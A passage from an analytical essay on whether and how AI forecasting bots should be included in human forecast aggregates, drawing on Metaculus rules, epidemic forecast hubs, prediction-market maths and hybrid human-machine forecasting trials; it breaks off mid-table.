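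In practice, people often face little accountability for their forecasts. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Accountability to a boss can also make forecasts worse, because a planner who answers to the sales director has a reason to be optimistic. The 2006 working paper cites a study of product managers at a multinational in which 92% thought office politics influenced their forecasts.

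Forecasters on public platforms are mostly volunteers, and many use pseudonyms. Nobody can make them explain their forecasts, but a platform can require a bot's operator to identify themselves and take responsibility for the bot.

Programs can also give reasons. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes asking a program from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, and it gave a 7% chance, with four main reasons and 212 sources. Few volunteers would document a forecast so thoroughly. But a program can't take the blame for a bad forecast, so an institution that needs someone to take it still has to name a person. That person could be responsible for choosing and monitoring the program without approving each forecast.

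### Catching a program's mistakes

Godzin's bot understated Nvidia's market value by a factor of three, which anyone following the company would have noticed. A person can also notice when a program has misread the question, confused thousands with millions or used last year's data, and may spot text that someone planted to mislead the program.

Even rare errors of this kind can noticeably worsen a program's accuracy. Suppose a program gives the right probability on 98% of questions but misreads the other 2%, giving 3% on those when the right figure is 97%. The misreadings add about 0.018 to its average Brier score, and a reviewer who corrects half of them removes about 0.009. If she also changes all the other forecasts by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, she adds about 0.010, so her review makes the score slightly worse overall.

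People misread questions too. In the supply-chain study, the retailer's staff often estimated how much stock would cover nearly all possible demand, though other managers could reasonably take their figures as the most likely level of sales. This explains some of the poor results of their upward adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin point out that the staff had never clearly defined what they were forecasting.

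Alexander's question about colds shows how a person can help without improving the estimate. He also put it to a program from another company, Preseen, which gave 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record. She noticed that the question could mean two things and answered 5% to 10%, depending on the meaning. Both programs' answers fell within that range. FutureSearch's program had flagged a related problem, that the United States doesn't track colds well enough to verify the outcome easily.

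Some forecasters now doubt how much supervision such programs need. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), and he now sees the open question as how much human supervision they still need. He thinks judgment matters less than he once did, because people often rely on it when a proper analysis would take too long. A program can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the answer, but he also lists faults that a supervisor might catch. Agents can't read some web pages. Like people, he notes, they also sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident in their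 reasoning, and they miss connections that other forecasters would make.

*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on combining people and machines, holds that human judgment remains critical in complex or uncertain fields and where data are scarce, because AI does worse there. De Neufville's examples suggest that agents are beginning to handle some of these cases, although he warns that their recent tournament results are not a strict comparison with people.

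Supervision can be worthwhile even if the supervisor is no more accurate than the program on average, as long as she can tell which of its forecasts are wrong. The sales planners could do this to some extent, but they lost much of the benefit by changing too many forecasts.

### What a crowd's aggregate represents

The remaining argument is that adding bots changes what an aggregate forecast means, even if the bots never make a mistake. An opinion poll is meant to find out what people think, so one that included answers from software would be a bad poll even if it predicted the election better. Metaculus calls its aggregate the Community Prediction, and readers may reasonably take it as the view of a community of people. On this argument, they should at least know if bots have been added.

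A purely human aggregate is also useful for judging programs. If a program forecasts r, people average h and the program has weight w in the aggregate, the gap between the program and the aggregate is (1 − w)(r − h). With a weight of 0.3, this gap is 30% smaller than the gap between the program and the human average. As programs gain weight, it gets harder to see where they disagree with people and which side turns out to be right.

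The reply is that most people consult a forecast to find out how likely something is. Someone deciding whether to evacuate wants the most accurate hurricane forecast and cares little about forecasters' beliefs as such. A forecasting platform is also a poor opinion poll, because its users choose whether to take part and which questions to answer, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. A representative survey would better measure what the public thinks.

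Excluding bots no longer guarantees that an aggregate reflects only human judgment. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. These forecasters can still add facts of their own, notice when a question has been misread, and explain their numbers. But the platform also records a forecast as human when someone has done none of this and just pasted in a program's answer.

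If several people submit the same program's number as their own, the program also gets an effective weight that nobody chose. If the program had entered under its own name, the aggregator could have set that weight and readers could have known about it.

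## Middle positions: separate aggregates, limited weights and money stakes

Metaculus lets programs forecast under their own names but leaves their forecasts out of its main aggregate. Epidemic forecasting projects include programs' forecasts in the aggregate, as long as every team follows the same technical rules. Prediction markets admit nearly anyone, and a program's influence on the price depends on how much money it risks.

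### Separate aggregates on Metaculus

Metaculus excludes bots from its aggregates by default, according to its FAQ as of October 2025. When an aggregate does include them, the sidebar shows the words "Include Bots", which suggests that inclusion is set for each question rather than chosen by each reader. Metaculus seems to have kept this default since, because the rules of its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* still name the "human community prediction" as the benchmark for bots.

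Bots have more access to prizes than to the aggregate. Metaculus's general competition rules (2025) make bots ineligible for prizes unless a particular competition allows them, but several now do. The table combines the summer 2026 rules that Metaculus announced with those for the 2027 contest it will host for Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

| Competition | Prize pool | Bots' position |
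|---|---|---|
| Seasonal bot tournament | $50,000, three times a year | Bots only |
| MiniBench | $1,000 every two weeks | Bots only |
| Market Pulse | $7,500 | Can win prizes alongside people |
| Metaculus Cup | $5,000 | Can enter but can't win prizes |
| Astral Codex Ten contest, 2027 | $10,000 | Can win prizes alongside people |

The seasonal tournament has 300 to 500 questions. MiniBench has about 60 per round, and software writes and resolves them, so developers get quick feedback, but the results are somewhat noisy. Market Pulse asks about financial quantities and, unlike the seasonal tournament, requires bots to keep updating their forecasts while a question is open. According to Alexander, a bot from Preseen recently beat all the human entrants in Market Pulse.

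Under the default rule, the Community Prediction would have ignored three of the Cup's five best scorers. A bot won the Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other bots came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. While the Cup was still running, Alexander wrote that Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. The human entrants shared the $5,000. The result is limited evidence against the default, because a Cup has only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part in the ranking. Nobody could have known in advance which bots to include.

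A separate aggregate is informative only if the two groups really are separate. Metaculus tries to keep people out of the bots' forecasts. Its first bot tournament required "no human in the loop", which Metaculus said meant that an owner's personal view of a question could not influence the bot's forecast. The 2026 tournaments keep that rule, allow each user one prize-eligible bot, and require a comment explaining the reasoning behind every forecast. Metaculus may also inspect the bots' code.

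Copying is harder to prevent. The same early rules let bots use any public forecast, including those on Metaculus. If every bot moved its estimate halfway to the Community Prediction, the published gap between bots and people would be half its true size. Metaculus dealt with this by asking bots the questions from its human tournament before it revealed the Community Prediction. It also hides the Community Prediction from people for a while after a question opens, so the first few forecasts don't sway the rest.

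Nothing comparable stops people from using programs. Metaculus allows human entrants to use AI tools as long as the final forecasts "reflect their own decisions and understanding". The platform can't easily tell whether someone thought about a program's forecast before entering it.

The 2027 contest will mix the groups further. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces that Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question. If people see these before entering their own numbers, the AI forecasts will enter the aggregate indirectly, through the human forecasters.

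Separate aggregates also leave readers who need one number to combine the two themselves. If people's median is 40% and the bots' median is 60%, the reader has to decide how much weight to give each, usually knowing less than the platform does about either group's record.

### Common rules in epidemic forecast hubs

A forecast hub collects predictions of quantities such as next week's hospital admissions for flu and combines them into an ensemble. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has organised flu forecasting challenges, called FluSight, since 2013. In April 2020, Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and the CDC published the hub's ensemble forecasts.

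Nearly all the contributors to these hubs are computer models, so there is no human aggregate to keep separate. People can take part on the same terms. During the pandemic, a group at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine used a web app to collect volunteers' predictions for Germany and Poland, combined them, and submitted the result to the German and Polish hub as another model. The hub needed no special category for it because its rules concern the form of a forecast, not who or what produced it.

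In recent FluSight seasons, a team has submitted one file a week. Each row lists a target, place, week, quantile and value. For example, a row might put the 90th percentile of flu admissions in Ohio two weeks from now at 850, meaning that the forecast probability of 850 or fewer admissions is 90%. The full format has 23 quantiles for each combination of place and week, so a team that covers the 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole over four weeks submits 23 × 53 × 4 = 4,876 values. Software checks each file for errors such as a 90th percentile below the 80th.

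Teams also supply a metadata file with the contributors' names, a licence, the data the model uses and a description of its method. They state whether the model is itself an ensemble and whether it draws on other models in the hub, which helps an organiser spot evidence that would otherwise be counted twice. A team can run as many models as it likes but can nominate only one or two for the official ensemble, so that a laboratory can't multiply its influence by submitting ten versions of the same model.

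The simplest ensemble gives every eligible model equal weight at each quantile. Taking the median limits the effect of an absurd figure that a team submits because of a data error or a malfunctioning model. The COVID-19 hub began with the mean and switched to the median in July 2020.

A trained ensemble sets the weights from recent accuracy instead. One method gives model i a weight proportional to

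exp(−θ × s_i)

where s_i is the model's recent error relative to the other models', and θ controls how strongly the ensemble rewards good records. With θ = 0, all the weights are equal. With θ = 5, three models whose relative errors are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 get 67%, 24% and 9%. The organiser picks the θ that would have worked best over the preceding weeks.

Evan Ray, Logan Brooks and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on the COVID-19 hub's data in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*. They concluded that an equally weighted median was a good choice for public-health use, because some models occasionally failed badly and the ranking of the models kept changing. Giving the better models more weight could help where they stayed good. But a model that did well while cases were rising might do badly after the peak,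 just when its weight was highest.

Common rules suit hubs partly because every model forecasts the same few targets each week, in the same format, and the outcomes are known within a month. Questions on a forecasting platform cover elections, share prices and court rulings, and entrants can choose which to answer. A platform could easily adopt a hub's file format, but not its system of weekly scores on identical targets.

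### Weights from past performance

Weighting by track record on a platform with mixed questions means comparing forecasters who have answered different questions. The Metaculus Prediction adjusted each user's forecasts for calibration and weighted them by track record. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* explains that it also extremized the result. For questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the plain Community Prediction. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024.

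A gain of 0.001 is tiny, and extremizing may account for some of it. But the 2021 figures come from volunteers who forecast in their free time, and bots vary more in skill. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in the summer 2026 bot tournament, a team of the top ten bots lost to the Pros by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 lost by 12.08. Weighting therefore has more room to improve an aggregate that admits every bot than one made up of volunteers.

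A new program has no record, and building a useful one takes many questions. Suppose its true average Brier score is 0.01 better than the existing aggregate's, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. After n questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√n. The program's advantage equals two standard errors at 400 questions, which is about one full season of the main bot tournament or seven rounds of MiniBench. More questions are needed if many of them depend on the same event.

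An aggregator has to give the program some weight in the meantime. A common statistical method is to start from the average for all newcomers and let the program's own results gradually replace it. Treat that average as if it were worth 100 questions, and suppose that new bots typically score 0.20. A bot that scores 0.10 on its first 25 questions then gets an estimated score of

(100 × 0.20 + 25 × 0.10) / 125 = 0.18

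If the bot keeps scoring 0.10 for 400 questions, the estimate falls to 0.12. A lucky start hardly changes a bot's weight, but an excellent bot also has to wait to gain weight. The starting value can't be too generous, or the operator of a failing bot will do better by closing the account and opening a new one. In the Metaculus bot tournament, a late entrant starts with 0 points in the middle of the leaderboard, so a bot that does worse than average soon has fewer points than a newcomer.

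Another solution is to require a track record before a forecaster joins the aggregate. For the 2017–18 flu season, a group of teams, the FluSight Network, built a trained ensemble by having each model forecast seven past seasons as if in real time. Reich and colleagues used those results to set the weights before the new season began. This works for a time-series model because the organiser can cut off its data at any date. A language model's training data may include the outcome, so a high score on last year's elections may reflect memory. Developers do test their bots on snapshots of old information, and Hindustan Times describes repeated testing of this kind as an advantage bots have over people. These tests help a developer improve a bot, but a platform can't safely use the results to set the bot's weight.

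Even a long record can be a poor guide to a bot's current accuracy, because the program behind the account can change. Metaculus' *FutureEval* found that the choice of language model made the largest difference to a bot's performance, and that good supporting software was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. A bot with good software but a year-old model could therefore do worse than a basic bot on the latest model. If its operator upgrades the model, most of the record comes from a program no longer in use. Counting recent questions more heavily keeps the bot's weight up to date, but leaves fewer questions to estimate it from.

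An aggregator who trusts none of these estimates can still limit the bots' influence as a group. If 274 bots and 50 people each have one vote, the bots hold 85% of the votes, and the median will usually fall where most of the bots are. The aggregator can instead take a weighted median in which the bots share 20% of the total weight and the people share 80%. Half the total weight lies below the median, so if every bot is above every person, the median falls at the 62.5th percentile of the people's forecasts (0.5/0.8). If every bot is below every person, it falls at the 37.5th percentile (0.3/0.8). The aggregate therefore stays within the middle quarter of the people's forecasts, however many bots join.

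A fixed 20% limit on bots' direct weight protects the aggregate against a flood of bad bots, but it also underuses good ones. The limit made more sense when the best bots were far behind the Pros than it does now. Bots can also have more than 20% influence, because people read their forecasts and may adjust their own.

### Markets and the weight of money

In a market, a newcomer can buy influence on its first day. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule shows how the price of that influence works. An automated market maker always offers to trade at the current price, and moves the price after each purchase by an amount that depends on a constant, b. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens. To move the price from p to a higher price q, a trader pays

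cost = b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and gains, if the event happens,

net gain = b × ln(q/p)

With b = 100, a program that moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 pays 100 × ln(0.5/0.3) = $51.08 for about 84.7 contracts, an average of 60 cents each. If the event happens, the contracts pay $84.73, a net gain of $33.65. If it doesn't, the program loses the whole $51.08.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the program's estimate. If the estimate is 70%, the expected profit is 0.7 × 33.65 − 0.3 × 51.08 = $8.23. If it is 60%, the same trade loses 24 cents on average, and the program does best to stop at a price of 0.6, for an expected profit of $2.01. A trader maximizes its expected profit by moving the price to its own estimate and leaving it there, which is why this counts as a proper scoring rule.

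The program's budget limits how far it can move the price. With b = 100 and only $5 to spend, it could move the price from 0.5 to about 0.524, whatever its forecast. Moving the price to 0.7 would cost ten times as much with b = 1,000 as with b = 100. Whoever runs the market therefore controls how far a given sum can move the price by choosing b. A larger b also increases the operator's maximum loss, which is b × ln 2 on a yes-or-no question that opens at 0.5, or $69 for b = 100.

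Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known prediction markets, match traders' orders with one another instead of using such a formula. The meaning of the price then depends on how traders decide their stakes. The clearest result assumes that everyone follows the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. A Kelly bettor chooses her stake to maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth. If she thinks the probability is p and the price π is lower, she spends (p − π)/(1 − π) of her wealth on Yes contracts.

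This has the same effect as spending a share p of her wealth on Yes contracts and the remaining 1 − p on No contracts. If the event happens, her wealth W becomes W × p/π. Traders only pass money among themselves, so their total wealth must be the same afterwards as before. That is possible only if

π = (W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

The price is therefore the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock worked out this result and its consequences in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012).

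Suppose a program has $300 and forecasts 80%, while people have $700 between them and all forecast 50%. The price is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, and the program stakes about $154. If the event happens, the program's wealth grows to $407, and its weight on the next question is 41%. If the event doesn't happen, the program has $146 left and a weight of 15%. The bets update the weights by performance without anyone keeping scores. The update is exactly what Bayes' rule would give if each trader's share of the money were the probability that this is the trader whose forecasts are right.

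Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock use this to show a limit on how badly the market can do. Over any number of questions, the price's total logarithmic score falls behind a given trader's by at most the natural logarithm of 1 over that trader's starting share of the money. The limit is 1.2 for a perfect newcomer who starts with 30% and 6.9 for one who starts with 0.1%. The market would fall 6.9 behind on a single question if it gave a 0.1% probability to something that the trader was certain would happen and that did happen. A newcomer with little money can still end up dominating the price, but the market makes more mistakes before then, so a small bankroll still causes a cold start.

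Cautious traders often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. The same paper shows that staking a share λ of it is equivalent to staking the full amount with a probability estimate of λp + (1 − λ)π, where p is the trader's own estimate and π is the price. If the program in the example staked half as much, it would bet at a price of 0.59 as if its estimate were 69.5%. A developer who sets a bot's stakes therefore also sets how much weight the bot gives to the market price relative to its own estimate.

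Unlike in the model, traders' weights in real markets depend on more than their performance. Traders bring in money they made elsewhere, so a rich person with poor judgment can have more influence than a highly accurate program with $1,000. Successful traders withdraw profits, which lowers their weight. Fees keep small disagreements out of the price, because a program that forecasts 60% has no reason to buy at 59 cents if the trade costs 2 cents.

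### Automated traders on Kalshi and Polymarket

Measuring what programs contribute to these markets is hard because trade records don't show whether software chose the trade. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see how often and how fast an account trades. Frequent, fast trading can suggest automation, but a person can choose trades and use software to place them, and one developer can run many accounts.

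Programs are well suited to arbitrage, which means profiting from prices that contradict each other. If exactly one of three candidates must win and their contracts cost 40, 30 and 25 cents, buying all three costs 95 cents and returns $1 whoever wins. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) searched Polymarket's records for arbitrage and estimated that traders had made about $40 million from it over the year to April 2025.

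The $40 million covers all arbitrageurs, human or not, and is little evidence of forecasting skill. The trader in the example has no opinion about the election. Her purchases push the three prices towards a total of $1, which makes them consistent, but they could still be badly wrong. A program that trades this way affects market prices without having a forecast to contribute.

The evidence about programs that forecast is mostly individual success stories. Hindustan Times reported that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had gained 6% since June on a starting portfolio of $100,000. One of its founders told Alexander that the company was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

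People hear about these cases because they turned out well. A trader with no skill who makes fair bets has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million, because fair bets leave her expected wealth at $35. If a million such traders bet in the way that maximized this chance, about 18 would succeed. Few traders take that much risk, and fees make the odds worse, so luck alone is not the most likely explanation for the Preseen result. The result is still a poor estimate of how well a typical trading bot does. Preseen's own bot did not make the top five in the same summer's Cup.

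The 6% gain is even less informative. The profit on 100 unrelated even-odds bets of $1,000 each has a standard deviation of $10,000, so a trader with no skill would often gain 6% or more on $100,000. FutureSearch may have spread its money more widely or found better odds, and a full list of its trades would allow a proper test. A useful study would choose a group of trading programs in advance and count the ones that lost everything.

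Profits also depend on how much mispricing other traders leave uncorrected. Alexander asked the trader who had made nearly $2 million whether he could multiply it by the same factor again. He said no, because Kalshi had a limited amount of easy money, his program had already taken it, and others with similar programs were now competing for the rest. In many markets a trader can put in only a few thousand dollars before the price reaches the right level. The programs probably have the most weight in small markets that few people research, where a modest stake can set the price. After a bot corrects such a price, it makes little more from it, even if the bot's continued monitoring keeps the price accurate.

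## Accuracy when forecasts are entered directly or passed through people

If everyone moves the same share of the way towards a program's forecast, entering that forecast directly gives the same average as passing it through people. In practice, people move by different amounts, and this makes the aggregate more accurate if they move further when the program is right than when it is wrong.

With either route, the possible gain depends on how much the program and the people disagree. Suppose people's average forecast has a mean Brier score of B_h, the program's has B_r, and the program has weight w. The combined forecast then scores

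(1 − w)B_h + wB_r − w(1 − w)D²

where D² is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The first two terms are a weighted average of the two scores, and the last is the benefit of disagreement. If the two are equally accurate and typically 20 percentage points apart, a weight of 0.1 improves the Brier score by 0.0036, and a weight of 0.5 improves it by 0.01. A less accurate program still helps if its score is worse by less than (1 − w)D², which is 0.036 at a weight of 0.1.

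### The SAGE trial

The fullest evidence on the two routes comes from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested combinations of human and machine forecasts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the competition. From April to November 2019, Benjamin and colleagues used one team's entry, SAGE, to forecast on 398 questions about topics such as oil prices, flu cases and battle deaths. The 547 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts.

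The team randomly assigned participants to three groups. Group B saw news articles and, where possible, a chart of past data. Group C also saw a forecast from an ARIMA model on the chart. Group D could switch between models, change the data they used and adjust their forecasts. The charts and model forecasts covered only 177 of the 398 questions. IARPA's evaluators separately ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool, who used a different website with no charts or models.

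SAGE also entered machine forecasts directly. Its aggregation formula kept the most recent 40% of human forecasts on each question and gave more weight to people with better records, those who updated often in small steps, and those who wrote longer explanations with more sources. In the best-performing version, a machine forecast counted as much as eight people of average skill on time-series questions and four on other questions, where the models were cruder. A machine forecast's share of the total weight therefore fell as more people answered. On a time-series question, it had half the weight alongside 8 average forecasters and a tenth alongside 72.

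The best official version of SAGE had a Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best control version, an improvement of about 10%. Both scores are on a scale from 0 to 2 and are averages over every day a question was open. Each side could also submit more experimental versions, and the best of those scored 0.3052 for SAGE and 0.3325 for the control.

Very little of this lead came from entering machine forecasts directly. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the aggregates to see which parts of the system had produced the official difference of 0.0333. Using SAGE's formula for human forecasts to combine the control group's forecasts alone accounted for about 31% of it. Using the formula to combine forecasts from both SAGE participants and controls accounted for about 97%. Adding the machine forecasts accounted for the rest, roughly 0.001.

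The winning version of SAGE used the control group's forecasts as well as its own participants', so it drew on about twice as many people as the control version it beat. Some of the gain from pooling may reflect what groups C and D learned from the models, but some probably came from the larger crowd. The headline result therefore shows that the whole system worked better than the control, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of machine forecasts.

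A further analysis estimated each route's effect using questions for which the team's strongest model was available. Aggregate forecasts from people who could see model forecasts had Brier scores 6% better than those from people who could not. Adding model forecasts at the aggregation stage improved the score by 2% to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own, so the trial can't show which route is better.

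The two estimates also measure different things. The 6% comes from comparing different people, so it includes any difference in skill between the groups. The gain at aggregation depends on the weight the team gave the models, which was probably small on questions with many forecasts. SAGE participants and controls made about 153,000 forecasts, or 384 per question. If 150 forecasts of average weight were still in the aggregate late in a question's run, a time-series model would have had only about 5% of the total weight. A larger weight might have increased the gain, or it might have added more of the models' errors to the aggregate.

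### Who benefited from seeing the models

Showing people the models did not make the average participant more accurate. Benjamin and colleagues standardized the scores in the table so that each question has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better.

| Group | Extra information | People | Mean | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 538 | −0.021 | −0.486 |
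| B | Charts and news | 190 | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| C | Charts, news and model forecasts | 158 | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| D | Adjustable models | 199 | 0.002 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best mean score, although its members saw neither charts nor models. The best quarter of scores was better in groups C and D than in the other two groups. On questions with charts, the corresponding figure for skilled forecasters was −0.618 with model forecasts and −0.545 in the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that models help people with enough expertise to know when and how to use them, and cite *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020) in support.

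Human-mediated entry needs this to beat a fixed formula, but the figures have another possible explanation. Scores varied more in group C than in group B (standard deviations of 1.143 and 0.987), though the two groups' means were almost equal. The model may have helped some people and misled others, which would improve the best quarter of scores even if nobody was especially good at judging the model. The aggregate could still benefit because SAGE gave more weight to people with good records.

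Giving people more control over the models did not help much either. The team had hoped that adjustable models would reduce algorithm aversion, but participants rarely used the controls. Group D also did not do well on the questions with charts.

### Different mistakes

The models and the crowd were about equally accurate overall but did badly on different questions. On 153 questions, the team compared its best simple model with its best aggregate of forecasts from group B, whose members had not seen any model's forecast. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.3. The model was more accurate than the average individual forecast but slightly less accurate than the human aggregate, partly because it made a few very bad forecasts.

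A correlation of 0.3 between scores does not by itself show that averaging will help much, because scores measure the size of errors and not their direction. On a yes-or-no question, two forecasts between 0% and 100% always miss in the same direction, so if the event happens, both are too low. Averaging them improves on their average score only to the extent that the forecasts differ, as the D² term shows. If a human forecasts 90%, a program forecasts 50% and the event happens, their scores are very different, but their average of 70% is still less accurate than the human forecast.

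An aggregator could do better by knowing in advance whether to trust the human aggregate or the machine forecast. Benjamin and colleagues looked for features of the questions and data that predicted this and found no clear pattern. By the end of the trial, they had enough results to train a statistical classifier and test it on questions excluded from the training. Its score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.69 at identifying machine forecasts that were worse than assigning equal probability to each possible answer, and 0.60 at identifying those that would beat the human aggregate. That might have been enough to filter out some bad forecasts, but not to choose reliably between the human aggregate and the machine forecast.

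Many of the worst machine forecasts came from bad data. Some sources revised their past figures, and the team sometimes used data that only roughly matched the question. The competition rules also made the models worse, because organisers could introduce a data source a few hours before a question opened and the team could not choose or tune a model by hand for each question. The team later thought it should have covered fewer questions and checked its data more carefully. The small gain from direct entry in this trial is therefore not a good guide to the gain from a well-maintained model, or from a language-model agent that can find its own data.

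### Questions with few human forecasts

Machine forecasts were more useful when there were fewer human forecasters. Benjamin and colleagues simulated a platform with more questions than its forecasters could cover by deleting random groups of users and recalculating the aggregates, repeating this 20 times. The aggregates became less accurate as they deleted more users, but those that included machine forecasts lost less accuracy.

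This is because SAGE automatically gives a model a larger share of the weight as the number of people falls, and uses the model's forecast as the aggregate if nobody answers. Passing the model's forecast through people can't protect the aggregate in this way.

The simulation is a limited test of a larger platform because it removed people at random, whereas real forecasters tend to skip obscure questions. Those may also be the questions that lack a good data series. Benjamin and colleagues describe the extent of the benefit as an open hypothesis.

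In another simulation, randomly discarding 38% of the human forecasts worsened the Brier score only from 0.397 to 0.402. Excluding people with poor results as questions resolved, and capping the number of forecasts on popular questions, improved the score to 0.375 while using 38% of the forecasts. This gain of about 6% is larger than the estimated gain from adding models at aggregation. A platform short of forecasters could therefore benefit from directing people to neglected questions as well as from adding programs.

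### The 2018 trial

An earlier trial in the same competition was less favourable to passing forecasts through people. In *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, Beger and Ward (2018) analysed about 49,000 forecasts on 156 questions. Some participants saw neither charts nor models, some saw charts, and some saw both. The machine forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.39, compared with 0.32 for volunteers and 0.43 for paid Mechanical Turk workers.

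In a regression, seeing a chart appeared to improve people's forecasts slightly, and seeing a model's forecast appeared to worsen them slightly. Both effects were tiny compared with the differences between people and between questions. They may also reflect who was in each group. The Mechanical Turk workers joined several weeks late, and the organisers put them only in the group that saw neither charts nor model forecasts and the group that saw both. The group that saw only charts therefore consisted entirely of volunteers, who were better forecasters.

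Comparing volunteers only with other volunteers doesn't solve the problem, because the model group did worse than the group with no aids even on questions that had no chart or model. The model group scored 0.38 on those questions and the group with no aids scored 0.31. On questions that had both, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.32 and 0.28. The paid workers are easier to compare, because those in the two groups both averaged 0.45 on questions without charts. Seeing a model forecast hardly affected their scores. On questions that had one, those who could see it scored 0.38 and those who could not scored 0.39.

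Beger and Ward also examined ten questions on which the machine forecasts did better than every human group. The machine's Brier scores were on average 55% below the average of all the groups. If people who saw the machine's forecasts had moved towards them, they should have done better than people who did not see them. Yet paid workers who saw the forecasts scored 25% worse than the average, and those who did not scored 23% worse. These questions exaggerate the machine's skill because they were selected for its success, but they still show that people got almost no benefit from accurate advice. Entering the machine's forecasts directly into the aggregate would have given them some influence on these questions, but also on questions where the machine was wrong.

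On one of the other questions, about Iraq's oil production in May 2018, the system used an inaccurate substitute for the official figures, and its chart pointed to the wrong answer. Volunteers who saw the chart and model scored 0.45, worse than the 0.11 of volunteers with no aids. But paid workers who saw the same display scored 0.18, better than the 0.35 of those who did not. Most of these groups made only a handful of forecasts. The case shows how an error could spread through people, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

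### Identifying the program's forecasts

Entering a program's forecasts directly may add little accuracy unless the aggregation formula distinguishes them from people's forecasts. Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues tested this in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020), using competition data from 2,240 people and three time-series models on 375 questions.

Their method trains a neural network to weight each forecast. The network represents each forecast as a list of numbers that includes its probabilities, its features and, optionally, a learned description of the forecaster. It represents the question's text as another list, called the anchor. It then calculates how well each forecast matches the anchor and converts the results into weights. A forecaster can therefore have much more weight on oil prices than on elections. On held-out questions, the network had a Brier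 score of 0.251, compared with 0.304 for the best conventional formula, which used recency, past performance and extremizing.

Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered (an ablation). They used only questions with both human and machine forecasts, and ran the network with and without the forecasters' identities.

| Forecasts used | Brier score without identities | Brier score with identities |
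|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.303 | 0.297 |
| Machine only | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| Both | 0.303 | 0.290 |

Adding the machine forecasts improved the score by 0.007, or about 2%, when the network was given forecasters' identities, but made no difference when it wasn't. The identities let the network learn from other questions how accurate each model and each person tended to be, and weight their forecasts accordingly. Otherwise, it had only the forecasts themselves and general features such as their timing.

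The difference is small, and Huang and colleagues report no significance test for it. They also split the questions at random, so the network could learn about a forecaster from questions that closed later than the one it was tested on. On a live platform, it could learn only from questions that had already resolved, and would probably learn less about each forecaster. But the result suggests a drawback when people paste a program's forecasts into their own accounts. The formula can't build up a record of the program's accuracy, only a mixed record for each person who copied it.

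### Better individuals and worse crowds

The studies described so far used time-series models. Language models can also discuss a question with the forecaster, which might make passing forecasts through people more effective. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this in November 2023 with 991 people recruited online. Each person forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the dollar's value in roubles, the number of commercial flights and Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power behind the currency).

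One group had GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best language models, which was told to forecast carefully, like a superforecaster. Another group had the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a much weaker model that was told not to forecast. Everyone had to use their assistant at least once, but could then use it as much or as little as they liked.

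People with the careful assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the biased assistant had errors 28% smaller. The question about Bitcoin's hash rate had a large effect on these averages, partly because some people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, the errors were 41% and 29% smaller. The table shows the errors of individuals and of each group's median, in standardized units.

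| Assistant | Individuals, all six questions | Median, all six questions | Individuals, without Bitcoin | Median, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
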